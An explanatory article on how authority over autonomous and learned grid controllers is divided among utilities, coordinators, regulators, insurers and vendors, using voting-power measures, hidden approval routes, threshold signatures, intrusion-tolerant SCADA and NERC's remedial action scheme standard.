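# Shared authority over autonomous control systems in critical infrastructure

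## What do autonomous controllers do in a power grid, and who has a claim to govern them?

An autonomous controller operates physical equipment without a person approving each action. Power grids have depended on such controllers for generations because some faults wreck equipment faster than an operator can read an alarm. Most of these controllers follow fixed rules written by engineers. A newer kind relies on a model trained on data, and utilities are now deciding how far to let it act alone.

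The utility that owns an autonomous grid controller, the bodies that coordinate the surrounding grid, public regulators, the insurer and the software vendor all have some claim to govern it, and none governs it alone. Their authority is divided partly by law and contract. The rest of the division depends on the speed of the equipment, since nobody can intervene in an event that ends in a tenth of a second by using a power that takes ten minutes to exercise.

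### How a grid stays within its limits

A grid stores very little of the energy it carries, so generators have to produce, second by second, what customers consume. In North America they turn in step to produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 Hz (Europe uses 50). When consumption exceeds production, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole connected network. The initial speed of the fall is

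rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the rated capacity of the running generators and H the energy in their rotors, expressed as seconds of full output. Take 50,000 MW of running generators with H at 4 seconds, and let a 1,000 MW plant fail. The frequency starts to fall at 0.15 Hz a second. At around 59.5 Hz, automatic relays in many parts of North America begin to disconnect customers, and if nothing else responded the grid would get there in a little over three seconds.

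Voltage is more local. It sags where demand is heavy and rises where lines are lightly loaded, and operators correct it with transformer taps, capacitor banks and the electronics of solar plants and batteries. The Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical constraint of 5% either side of the nominal voltage, or 131,100 to 144,900 volts on a 138,000-volt line.

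Lines can also carry only so much power, because current heats the conductor, which expands and sags towards whatever is beneath it. Operators must leave spare capacity in case a line fails. If two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW, operators can send only 500 MW through the pair, because if one fails, the other suddenly has to carry the whole load.

### What already acts without a person

The fastest common controller is the protection relay. It measures current and voltage at one point, and when the readings match a fault, such as a tree across a line, it signals a circuit breaker to open. Together, they typically clear a fault on a high-voltage line within about a tenth of a second.

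Automatic generation control works over seconds. A computer at the control centre repeatedly calculates the area control error, which in simplified form is

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10B × (f − f₀)

B is a negative number that expresses how strongly the area should respond to changes in frequency, in MW per tenth of a hertz. Suppose B is −50, the area exports 30 MW less than scheduled, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz. The error is −30 − 10, or −40 MW, and the computer signals generators to raise their output by about 40 MW. Operators watch the process but do not approve each signal.

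A remedial action scheme detects predetermined grid conditions and takes corrective action, such as tripping generation or load. In the earlier example of two 500 MW lines, the pair can safely carry 800 MW if a scheme trips 300 MW of generation as soon as one line opens. If the scheme fails to act, the surviving line carries 60% more than its rating. Because of this risk, several bodies examine such schemes before they go into service.

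Customers' equipment also acts on its own. Rooftop solar inverters disconnect or change their output when voltage or frequency leaves a preset band, and data centres switch to backup supplies. Control room operators may see only an unexplained change in demand.

### Fixed logic and learned models

All of these can run on fixed logic. An engineer can read a relay's settings and work out in advance what it will do for any pair of readings, and its behaviour stays the same until someone changes a setting or a part fails. Relays can still trip when they should not, and two well-designed schemes can interact badly, but investigators can usually replay the inputs and find the rule responsible.

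Engineers building a learned controller choose a goal and a training method, and training on records or simulations sets the model's parameters. They can test the controller on thousands of cases and still be unable to tell from the parameters what it will do in the next one. Retraining may change its responses in situations where nobody intended a change. Some models keep learning in service, so the version in use can drift from the one that was approved, though a utility can insist on freezing the model between updates.

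Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for automatic generation control, battery dispatch and network switching. Stewart and colleagues warn that a badly trained policy or a malicious input could push the grid past its limits. They add that training in a simulator helps only as far as the simulator matches the real grid, and that good grid models are hard to obtain. One answer is a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. The problem remains open, and *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) lists safe control and certification among its research topics for energy.

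"Autonomous" and "learned" are separate properties. A relay acts autonomously without any AI, and a learned forecast is AI but isn't autonomous if a person reads it before acting.

### How much of the AI in use acts alone

Most of the AI that utilities have publicly described gives advice. ERCOT, the Texas system operator, presents machine learning as decision support that can give its staff real-time recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). California's system operator has been piloting an assistant that reads free-form outage reports and matches them with grid data, according to Stewart and colleagues. Southern California Edison has a chatbot for the engineers who run its communications network. The California utility PG&E draws on 5.5 million meters, 600 infrared cameras and 1,600 weather stations that use AI to forecast fire risk, according to E&E News'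 *AI could make power grid more efficient*.

The newer examples also do not establish that a learned model controls high-voltage equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) demonstrated several tools in March 2026 in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). One answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms. Another runs grid studies, but first drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In December, *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) described joint work by ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections.

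Stewart and colleagues' report contains no clear example of a learned controller in service that measures the grid and acts on it without a person in between. They write that utilities still approach fully autonomous optimisation cautiously, but they offer Entergy Louisiana as a success, and it is the closest example in the report. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes by rerouting power and isolating problems automatically. People are still involved when a predicted failure leads to a crew being sent. Automatic rerouting needs no person, but utilities have long done it with fixed logic, and the report does not show which switching was commanded by a learned model and which by ordinary automation.

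Learned control may be further along in smaller equipment. The same report's survey of commercial products includes software that uses AI to dispatch batteries and other small resources, learns customers' habits to control their devices at peak demand, or bids batteries into power markets. The survey relies largely on vendors' descriptions, so it is better evidence of what is for sale than of how many utilities let the software run unattended. Still, it suggests that learned control will reach the grid through customers' devices and privately owned batteries before the transmission control room.

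Equipment can also act on software's advice without anyone reading it. In the large US power markets, software recalculates generators' output roughly every five minutes, partly from a short-term demand forecast. If a learned model supplies that forecast, its errors affect dispatch even though nobody has given the model control of a generator. EPRI's experimental protection agent could have a similar but slower effect. Its tasks include checking how relays coordinate and updating their settings in engineering studies, so it could influence what a relay does years later without ever operating a breaker.

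Regulators do not have a full count of the autonomous controllers in the grid. On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI at gas, water and electric utilities, as reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026). Utilities must explain twice a year how they use AI and what kind of model they use, with the first filings due within 60 days, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which involves operating a breaker directly. An inventory organised by type of model will not by itself show which systems act on their own, so the commission would also have to ask what each system's output is connected to.

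### The example controller

In a hypothetical case, a utility owns a 200 MW battery and the substations around it, and runs both with a learned controller. Every few seconds, the controller chooses voltage settings for the local equipment and how fast the battery should charge or discharge.

A separate piece of fixed logic checks each command. It blocks any setting that would take voltage more than 5% from nominal, keeps the battery's charge within a safe range, and limits changes in the battery's output to 20 MW a minute. The one exception to that last limit is a fixed rule in the battery's inverters that responds to sudden changes in frequency. The learned model cannot alter this rule.

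The vendor retrains the model and delivers a new version every three months. The model does not learn between versions. An insurer covers damage to the equipment and the utility's liability to others, under a policy that comes up for renewal each year. The whole installation lies in one reliability coordinator's area. If someone stops the controller, the equipment returns to a fallback state, meaning a tested, simpler way of operating. Here the fallback is a fixed daily battery schedule and ordinary voltage regulators.

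### The parties

*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the US national laboratory NLR, includes a diagram that arranges North America's grid organisations by scale, from the nation down to the home. NERC, near the top, writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them for the United States. A reliability coordinator has the widest view of an area and the highest operating authority over its reliability. Below it, a system operator keeps supply and demand balanced in a grid area, and keeps the grid within its operating limits, in real time.

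In Europe, a transmission system operator (TSO) runs the high-voltage network. A regional coordination centre calculates limits and proposes actions for several TSOs, but the TSOs remain responsible for security.

| Party | What it knows best | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the utility) | The condition and daily running of its equipment | The equipment, income, and recovery of its costs from customers |
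| System operator | The live state of its own area | Balance, to the point of having to cut customers off |
| Reliability coordinator | Conditions across neighbouring areas | Containment of a failure that spreads |
| Planner | Models of the grid months or years ahead | The validity of studies that assumed other behaviour |
| Regulator | What companies file, often after the event | Public money and public confidence |
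| Insurer | Claims across many clients, and what the policyholder disclosed | Claim payments, up to the policy's limit |
| Vendor | The model, its training and its faults at other sites | The contract and its reputation, with liability often capped |
| Customer | Which of its own uses can tolerate an interruption | Supply, and sometimes safety |

The vendor understands the learned model best, but its contract may limit what it pays if the model fails. Customers can lose far more and usually know nothing about the controller. The utility falls between them in both knowledge and potential losses, and its position depends on its size. Stewart and colleagues observe that large utilities can test several tools and build their own, whereas small ones often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to get them adjusted. They also warn that suppliers may not last as long as the equipment.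 If the vendor of the example controller went bankrupt, the utility would still own the battery but might have nobody able to retrain the model.

One vendor can also serve many utilities. Itron, which makes electricity meters, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, and voltage optimisation is one possible use. A faulty update to such a platform could appear in many places at once, and no single utility could see the pattern.

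### Decision rights, and how long they take to use

A decision right is a recognised power to propose, approve, command, refuse, stop, change or audit. All seven could be used in an ordinary year of running the example controller. The vendor proposes a new version of the model and the utility approves it. On a hot evening the system operator commands 150 MW from the battery through an operating instruction (a real-time command to another grid party), and the utility refuses because a cooling pump has failed. A night shift sees voltage settings swinging back and forth and stops the controller. Engineers change the battery's charge limits in spring, and the regulator audits the logs.

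Override and review are easy to confuse with these powers. A party uses an override to replace the action of a controller or another party with its own while the system is running. A review lets a party examine and comment, but does not by itself prevent anything. A refusal is a veto only if the other parties cannot get around it, even by acting together.

Relays and inverters act within milliseconds, before anyone can use any of these rights, and people find out afterwards. Commanding, refusing, stopping and overriding happen over minutes. North American rules, for instance, give operators at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of the limits that guard against cascading failure. Proposals, approvals and changes to settings or software take weeks or months, and New York's audit runs on a similar timescale, with filings twice a year. Standards, electricity rates and new lines take years.

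AI is shortening some of the slow processes. Southwest Power Pool, which coordinates the grid in part of the central United States, takes 18 to 27 months to study how a new generator would affect its network. According to Stewart and colleagues, it estimates that an AI tool could cut this time by up to 80%, to roughly four to five months. People whose only right is to comment on these studies would then have less time to do so.

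The gap between minutes and milliseconds is harder to close. Suppose the example controller begins to discharge the battery when it should not, and the operators need five minutes to notice, agree and stop it. The largest unwanted change in output is

ΔP = r × T

where r is the fastest change the limits allow and T is the time people need, up to the battery's full range. With the cap of 20 MW a minute, the answer is 100 MW. Without it, the battery could swing from full charging to full discharging, a change of 400 MW, in under a second, and the right to stop it would arrive after the damage. The operators' right is worth something only because someone set the cap beforehand.

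The cap makes a battery less useful, because part of its value is its speed. In the earlier frequency example, customers start losing power after three seconds, and a battery held to 20 MW a minute would contribute only 1 MW in that time. This is why the fixed frequency rule bypasses the cap. Each such exception gives some authority back to whoever designs and approves the fast response, and the system operator, the utility and the insurer may well disagree about how large the exception should be.

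*Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, an opinion piece in the trade publication EEPower, argues that any AI action that changes the grid "needs to trace back to a human decision or a human-approved protocol". When actions happen too fast for a person to decide on each one, only the protocol is possible. For a relay, that is a substantial safeguard, because whoever approves the settings has in effect approved every action that follows from them. It is a weaker safeguard for a learned model, because the approver has seen test results and accepted the outer limits, but not each choice the model may make within them. The piece is advocacy, and it does not settle whether a trained model counts as a protocol.

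People need records of how a controller behaves to revise its limits as they learn more. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that few utilities could work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. If it holds for the example controller, the utility could still stop the system after a bad night, but neither the utility nor the insurer would know which limit to tighten before restarting it.

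Water and gas networks hold a reserve in their tanks and pipes, so pressure often drifts over minutes or hours and people have more time to step in than they do on a power grid, although pumps and compressors also trip automatically. Railways, like power grids, have automatic protection, which brakes a train without waiting for the driver. But stopping a train usually makes it safe, whereas a grid has to keep running while someone takes a controller out of service.

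## How can one tell who really holds a veto?

A party with a contractual right to refuse a change to a controller has a veto only if the others cannot make the change without its consent. To find out, one has to check every way the change could happen, including those not listed on the approval form.

Some formal votes give their holder no power. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a proposal needed twelve to pass. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that Luxembourg could never affect the outcome. Its vote would have mattered only if the other countries had cast exactly eleven votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

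### Coalitions that can act and coalitions that can block

The mathematics comes from the theory of simple games, which *The topology of simple games* (2025) credits to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, with a narrower version by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Let N be the set of all parties. A function v gives the value 1 to every group of parties, or coalition, that can make the change happen, and 0 to every other coalition. The main condition is that extra support never hurts:

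if v(S) = 1 and S ⊆ T, then v(T) = 1

A coalition S is sufficient if v(S) = 1. A sufficient coalition is minimal if it would stop being sufficient whichever member left. A coalition S is blocking if the parties outside it cannot make the change without it, so that v(N \ S) = 0. (*Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses a narrower definition, under which a blocking coalition must also be insufficient.) A party holds a veto if it belongs to every sufficient coalition. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) gives the example of the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes but a "no" from any of the five permanent members defeats it.

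Suppose the utility wants to raise the example controller's cap on changes in battery output from 20 to 40 MW a minute. If the response still takes five minutes, the largest unwanted change in output would double to 200 MW. Under the agreed rule, raising the cap requires approval from the utility (U), the reliability coordinator (C), and either the insurer (I) or the regulator (R). The vendor (V) has no vote.

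There are two minimal sufficient coalitions, {U, C, I} and {U, C, R}. The utility and the coordinator belong to both, so each holds a veto. The change needs the consent of only one of the insurer and the regulator, so neither can block it alone, but they can block it if both refuse.

### Counting how often each party matters

The Banzhaf index, named after the American jurist John Banzhaf, quantifies these positions. To calculate it, one lists every sufficient coalition and marks as critical each member whose withdrawal would make the coalition insufficient. A party's Banzhaf share is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all parties.

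| Sufficient coalition | Critical members |
|---|---|
| U, C, I | U, C, I |
| U, C, R | U, C, R |
| U, C, I, R | U, C |

The utility and the coordinator are critical three times each, and the insurer and the regulator once each. The total is eight, so the shares are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. In the coalition of all four, neither the insurer nor the regulator is critical, because either one alone could leave without stopping the change.

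Now suppose that the vendor's quarterly software package can also replace the fixed logic containing the cap. The utility and the vendor can then raise the cap together through an update, unless something forces them to seek fresh approval after a software change. The approval rule is unchanged, but {U, V} has become a third minimal sufficient coalition, and there are now eleven sufficient coalitions.

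| Sufficient coalitions | Number | Critical members in each |
|---|---|---|
| U and V, alone or joined by C, by I, by R, or by I and R | 5 | U, V |
| U, V and C, with I, R or both | 3 | U |
| U, C, I | 1 | U, C, I |
| U, C, R | 1 | U, C, R |
| U, C, I, R | 1 | U, C |

The utility is critical eleven times, the vendor five, the coordinator three, and the insurer and the regulator once each, for a total of 21, so their shares are 11/21, 5/21, 3/21, 1/21 and 1/21. Only the utility can still block the change alone. The coordinator has lost its veto and now needs the vendor or the utility to refuse as well. The insurer and the regulator used to be able to block as a pair, but now they need the vendor to refuse too.

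Felsenthal and Machover warn against using Banzhaf shares to compare a party's power under two different rules. The shares always add up to one, so they are suitable only for comparing parties under the same rule. The fall in the coordinator's share from 3/8 to 1/7 therefore does not show that it has lost more than 60% of its power. For comparisons between rules, Felsenthal and Machover recommend an older measure by Lionel Penrose, which is the probability that a party could reverse the result by changing its own vote if everyone voted at random. They also describe James Coleman's measure of the power to prevent action, which is the probability that a party is critical given that the proposal passes.

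| Party | Penrose measure, before → after | Power to prevent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 6/16 → 11/16 | 1 → 1 |
| Vendor | 0 → 5/16 | 0 → 5/11 |
| Coordinator | 6/16 → 3/16 | 1 → 3/11 |
| Insurer | 2/16 → 1/16 | 1/3 → 1/11 |
| Regulator | 2/16 → 1/16 | 1/3 → 1/11 |

The coordinator's power has halved on the Penrose measure. Coleman's measure is more useful for finding vetoes because it equals 1 for a party with a veto and is lower for everyone else. A Banzhaf share doesn't show who has a veto, since each permanent member of the Security Council has one but holds a share of only about a sixth.

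Under the original rule, a rival index by Shapley and Martin Shubik would give 5/12 each to the utility and the coordinator and 1/12 each to the insurer and the regulator. It estimates how the winners would divide a fixed prize. Unlike such a prize, a new battery limit affects supporters and opponents alike, so the Penrose and Banzhaf measures fit the case better.

These figures are calculated from the rule alone and don't account for how the parties behave. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which is formal and doesn't produce equal results. The calculation assumes each party decides as if by flipping a coin, independently of the others. But the vendor depends on the utility for its contract and will rarely refuse what the utility wants. If the two always act together, they decide every result without the coordinator, the insurer or the regulator.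 The coordinator's 3/21 therefore probably overstates its power.

### Looking for the routes nobody listed

The count is only as reliable as the list of routes it is based on, and the update route was easy to find because the example was built to include it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, August 2026) presents a method for working out which coalitions can cause a given action in a real system. All three authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a Chinese company that funded the paper and whose own system is the main case study.

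The method starts from one concrete action, such as raising the cap. The analyst lists every complete way of bringing it about, including updates, recovery procedures, overrides and maintenance access. For each route, the analyst records which independent "trust domains" must contribute. A trust domain is everything that falls under common control, or that one break-in would expose. The final step is to discard any set of domains that contains a smaller set from another route. What remains are the minimal sufficient coalitions:

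minimal coalitions = min { Req(w) : w is a feasible route }

Req(w) is the set of domains that route w needs, and "min" removes any set that contains another set in the collection. For the example controller, the approval routes give {U, C, I} and {U, C, R}, and the update route gives {U, V}.

Counting domains instead of signatures can give a very different answer. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a payment needs approval from two of three approvers. If one identity department can recover all three approvers' credentials, it can supply both approvals, so the payment effectively needs only one consent.

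Wu and colleagues treat a veto as a power over a particular route, so a refusal on one route shows nothing about the others. Before calling a refusal independent of another group, they test whether that group could change the rule behind the refusal, supply everything the rule requires, disable it, or bypass it. In the example, the update bypasses the coordinator. The utility and the vendor could get the same result by editing the software's list of required approvers. Every change would then still pass through the approval step, and the records would look normal.

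The method deals with what parties can do, whether or not they are allowed to. If the contract forbids unapproved changes to the cap, the utility and the vendor would breach it by making one, and fear of the consequences may well stop them. But the contract protects the coordinator only if the coordinator finds out about the change. Wu and colleagues therefore ask separately who can write, keep, suppress and certify the record of an action. If the utility and the vendor control the only log, the coordinator has neither a technical veto nor a dependable way to enforce its legal one.

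Their own case study, of a hardware device that produces digital signatures, shows how far a count can fall. In normal use, five domains must contribute: the host computer, the user, a cloud service, a component that accepts or refuses requests, and a component that signs. The source material also revealed a way to replace the credentials that the device trusts. Including that route reduces the number to three, because the user and the cloud service are no longer needed, although their two signatures were supposed to authorise the action. The host computer still cannot complete a signature alone.

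Even the figure of three is provisional. Wu and colleagues leave open whether every route in a deployed device passes through the component that can refuse, and whether its refusal would stop every route. They assumed that different parties control the two hardware components, and could not determine who controls updates, recovery or the preservation of records. The company has an interest in its own framework, but this result is not favorable to its product, which makes it more believable. Outsiders cannot check the result yet because the firmware and design documents are not public. The case is good evidence that a formal count of approvals can mislead, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens in power grids.

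### Unanimity or three out of five

If hidden routes are the danger, it may seem safest to close them and require everyone's consent. This has a price. Suppose all five parties in the example have a vote, and each answers a request for a useful change in time with probability 0.95. If they act independently, all five approvals arrive in time with probability

0.95⁵ = 0.774

If any three approvals are enough, one adds up the chances of getting exactly three, four or five:

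10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ = 0.9988

Suppose each party wrongly approves a harmful change with probability 0.1. By the same formulas, the probability that the change is approved is 0.00001 if all five parties must agree and 0.0086 if three of the five must agree. The inputs are illustrative, but they can also be applied to the two versions of the example.

| Rule | Useful change approved in time | Harmful change passes |
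|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.774 | 0.00001 |
| Any three of five | 0.9988 | 0.0086 |
| U and C, and either I or R | 0.900 | 0.0019 |
| The same, with the U and V update route | 0.948 | 0.0117 |

Out of a thousand useful changes, a unanimity rule delays about 226 and a three-out-of-five rule about one. Out of a thousand harmful changes, the three-out-of-five rule lets through about nine and unanimity almost certainly none. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, unanimity is better only when a harmful change does more than about 2,600 times as much harm as delaying a useful one. That ratio is not absurd for a cap whose failure could black out a city, but it probably is for routine voltage settings. Unanimity also lets any party delay a change that would make the controller safer.

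The last row of the table suggests that update routes survive because they get more useful changes through on time, which the people running the equipment notice every month. The sixfold rise in harmful changes is much harder to notice because harmful proposals are rare.

### Five approvals and one study

The figure of 0.00001 comes from multiplying five chances of error, which is correct only if the errors are independent. If all five parties instead follow a single study by the vendor, and that study wrongly clears a harmful change with probability 0.1, the change passes with probability 0.1 under either rule. For unanimity, that is ten thousand times the calculated figure. A late study would also delay every approval.

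Even a little dependence on the same study removes most of unanimity's advantage. Suppose the study misleads everyone in only 1% of harmful cases, and the parties err independently in the rest. A harmful change now gets past unanimity with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.01, and past three-out-of-five with probability 0.018. Unanimity was more than 800 times safer when all errors were independent, but is now less than twice as safe. Adding a sixth or seventh approver who reads the same study would change almost nothing.

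Something similar happened in February 2025, when thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Its signers approved malicious transactions because attackers had tampered with the wallet software's interface, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM.

Relying on another party's study can also transfer power without any breach or deception. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough, because she might do worse by choosing for herself.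 The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E) × e

If the coordinator has the staff to study one proposed change in five, and the vendor understands its own proposal 95% of the time, the vendor in effect decides about three times in four (0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76), even though the coordinator could refuse every time. Too many decisions and too little time both reduce the share of changes the coordinator can study, and grid coordinators are often short of time.

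The model was built for hierarchies inside organisations, and the coordinator is not the vendor's boss. The coordinator could also keep its veto real by refusing whatever it had not studied, though this would delay most useful changes. Still, the model covers a gap in the method of Wu and colleagues, who count any decision a party is free to make as an independent contribution, however poorly informed. Their tests would catch an automatic check that accepts whatever the vendor sends, but not an overworked engineer who does the same. Detecting that would require asking how often the coordinator has refused and whether it can run its own study.

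### Building the consents into the equipment

Some techniques make it harder to act without the required consents. With a threshold signature, the parties hold separate shares of a secret digital key. Any group with enough shares can produce a valid signature, a smaller group cannot, and nobody needs to assemble the whole key. The controller accepts a new limit only if the signature is valid.

The original rule for the example controller fits this scheme. The utility and the coordinator each get three of eight shares, the insurer and the regulator each get one, and signing requires seven. The utility and the coordinator have six between them, so they need one of the other two, and no group can reach seven without both of them. This works because the rule can be written as a weighted vote. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* notes that some rules cannot be written this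 way. Those rules would need a more complicated scheme.

A valid signature proves that someone used seven shares. It doesn't prove that the holders understood the change or read different studies, or that one administrator could not have recovered several parties' shares. It protects only the routes on which the equipment checks it. If an update can remove the check, the utility and the vendor are in the same position as before the check was added. Collecting signatures takes far too long for the battery's second-by-second commands, so the technique suits changes to limits and software.

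Replicated control servers work at the speed of operations. A conventional control room has one main server that gathers readings and sends out commands, with a backup in case it fails. An intruder who takes over the main server can send false commands. Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*, describe a system called Spire, in which several servers must agree. To tolerate f compromised servers while k others are offline for cleaning, it needs

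n = 3f + 2k + 1

servers, or six for one of each. Four of the six must take part in each agreement. Any two groups of four have at least two members in common, and at most one of these is compromised, so an honest server links every decision to the next. An intruder with one server cannot make the rest accept contradictory histories.

In 2017 a team of professional hackers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a commercial control system set up according to recommended practice. They got into the commercial system within hours and took control of a device that operates breakers. They failed against Spire over two days, although Babay and colleagues attribute this mostly to careful network settings and encryption. The third day was a better test of replication, because the organisers gave the attackers access to one of the four servers, and later full control of it along with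 the source code. They still could not disrupt the system. In 2018 a six-server version ran for six days in a mothballed power plant, where it controlled three real breakers and updated operators' screens faster than the plant's commercial system. These were short trials on small equipment, and Babay and colleagues accept that the hackers might have done damage with more time.

The guarantee fails if more than f servers are compromised, and a single attack can compromise all of them if they are identical. Spire therefore compiles the program differently for each server. This does not protect against a mistake in the program's logic, which every version shares. If six servers ran the example controller's learned model on the same readings and the model made a mistake, all six would agree on the same bad command.

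If one utility owns all six servers, their agreement represents the consent of only one party. *Network-Attack-Resilient Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*, an earlier paper on Spire, reports a test with servers in two control centres and two data centres spread over 250 miles, so the coordinator could in principle run some of them. But a server that only confirms that the others have processed the same data correctly gives its owner no say in what the controller does. To give the coordinator a say, its server would have to check each command against limits the coordinator had set, and the equipment would have to reject any command that failed the check.

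## Who must approve an automatic scheme before it is switched on?

In North America, the owner of a remedial action scheme may not put it into service until the area's reliability coordinator approves it. If the scheme spans several coordinators' areas, each coordinator must approve it. NERC sets this rule in standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which is the most complete working precedent for a veto over an automatic grid controller.

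The standard took effect on January 1, 2021, and is still in force. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), an August 2026 briefing from the body that enforces reliability standards in Texas, still lists the standard's deadlines and includes no successor among the standards due to take effect later.

### Why FERC held back the earlier rules

In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 reliability standards that NERC had filed. Three of the rest would have made regional organisations responsible for reviewing automatic schemes, keeping a database of them and reassessing them every five years. NERC had not filed the procedures that the regions would follow, so FERC called these standards "fill-in-the-blank" and refused to act on them until NERC filed the procedures. FERC did approve a rule requiring owners to keep evidence of review, so for more than thirteen years owners had to document reviews even though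 nobody could enforce the rules for conducting them.

Reviews still took place, but Henneberg and Erwin report in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that every region had its own process and several had their own definition of a scheme. The two utility engineers, who helped draft the replacement standard, counted 552 schemes, including 282 in the West and 117 in the Northeast. They say FERC also objected to a potential conflict of interest, because the regional organisations that reviewed companies' schemes also audit those companies and enforce the standards against them.

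The replacement gives the review to reliability coordinators. NERC's drafters argued that coordinators see a wide enough area to spot interactions between schemes, and are less likely than planners or owners to have a stake in the result. FERC agreed in Order 837, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (September 2017). MISO, which coordinates the grid in much of the central United States, had objected that schemes spanning several areas would be hard to oversee. FERC replied that MISO could seek changes through NERC's process.

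Regional criteria still exist. Members of the north-eastern regional body approved a revised set in October 2025, partly to align it with NERC's standards, according to *Summary of Proposed NPCC Criteria Directory 7* (2025) from IESO, Ontario's system operator.

### From submission to approval

In the earlier example, a scheme lets two 500 MW lines carry 800 MW by tripping 300 MW of generation when one line opens. Before switching it on, the owner must send the coordinator the scheme's drawings, trigger conditions, actions and settings, along with a summary of the studies behind it. The owner must also explain how it will test the scheme and show that the scheme does not interact badly with others.

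The studies must cover two kinds of failure. The scheme might do nothing when a line opens, leaving the other line overloaded, or it might trip 300 MW when nothing is wrong. On the 50,000 MW grid of the earlier frequency example, a false trip would start the frequency falling at 0.045 Hz a second. Unless the coordinator grants an exemption, the grid must still perform acceptably if any single component of the scheme fails, whether that failure prevents a needed trip or causes a false one. To guard against a missed trip, the owner can install duplicate equipment or arrange to trip more generation than necessary, so that enough is disconnected even if one breaker fails. To prevent false trips, the owner can require two of three sensors to agree.

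The reliability coordinator (RC) has four full calendar months to review the submission and reply in writing, unless it and the scheme's owner agree on another schedule. It works from a checklist but may ask about anything that affects reliability. If it finds problems, the owner must resolve all of them to obtain approval. Either side may propose a solution, but "the RC has the final decision".

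Once the coordinator has sent its comments, neither it nor the owner has a deadline. NERC's drafters thought none was necessary, because the owner wants its scheme in service and the coordinator wants the reliability problem solved. That reasoning holds when the scheme fixes a reliability problem, but the drafters also acknowledge that owners install some schemes for economic advantage, and a coordinator loses little by letting one of those wait. If the coordinator's review is late, the scheme isn't approved by default and stays off. A coordinator that is more than 90 days late commits a severe violation.

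With one owner U and two affected coordinators C₁ and C₂, the only minimal sufficient coalition is {U, C₁, C₂}. Each coordinator therefore holds a veto, and the scheme stays off if they disagree. A coordinator may invite planners or regional technical groups to take part "without decision authority", so these participants have at most a right of review. The standard gives no role to the vendor or the insurer.

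Anyone who owns part of a scheme counts as an owner, which complicates approval. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016), the utility company WEC Energy Group complained of a "patchwork" of responsibility and asked for a single responsible owner. The City and County of San Francisco pointed out that an owner's share might be one sensing device. NERC's drafters replied that owners could work together on a submission, but each would have to show that it had taken part. So the owner of an essential sensor can hold up a scheme unless the other owners can replace that sensor.

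The coordinator can also veto the permanent retirement of a scheme. If the two lines still carry 800 MW, the owner cannot retire the equipment that makes this safe just to avoid maintaining it.

The veto's usefulness depends on how well the coordinator can study the schemes it receives. When FERC estimated the standard's paperwork costs, it allowed for one review per coordinator a year, taking 16 hours of an engineer's time and four of a clerk's. Complicated schemes presumably take longer, but 16 hours is not much time to find a mistake that the owner's own engineers missed. The workload may also grow. In June, Levitt, Thomas and colleagues (2026) presented *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* to FERC staff, making the case for using such schemes to connect new generators and large loads quickly and cheaply.

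### What happens after approval

The planning coordinator, which studies the grid's future needs, checks at least every five years whether each scheme in its area still works as intended. New lines or growing demand can make a sound scheme unsafe. If demand at a substation doubles, a scheme that disconnects the substation removes twice as much load as the original study assumed. The first evaluations of older schemes were due by January 1, 2026, according to Coyne.

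The planning coordinator cannot withdraw approval. It reports any deficiency to the owner and the reliability coordinator, and the owner then has six months to submit a corrective plan. The planning coordinator's review may not be independent, since the same organisation can also be registered as the reliability coordinator.

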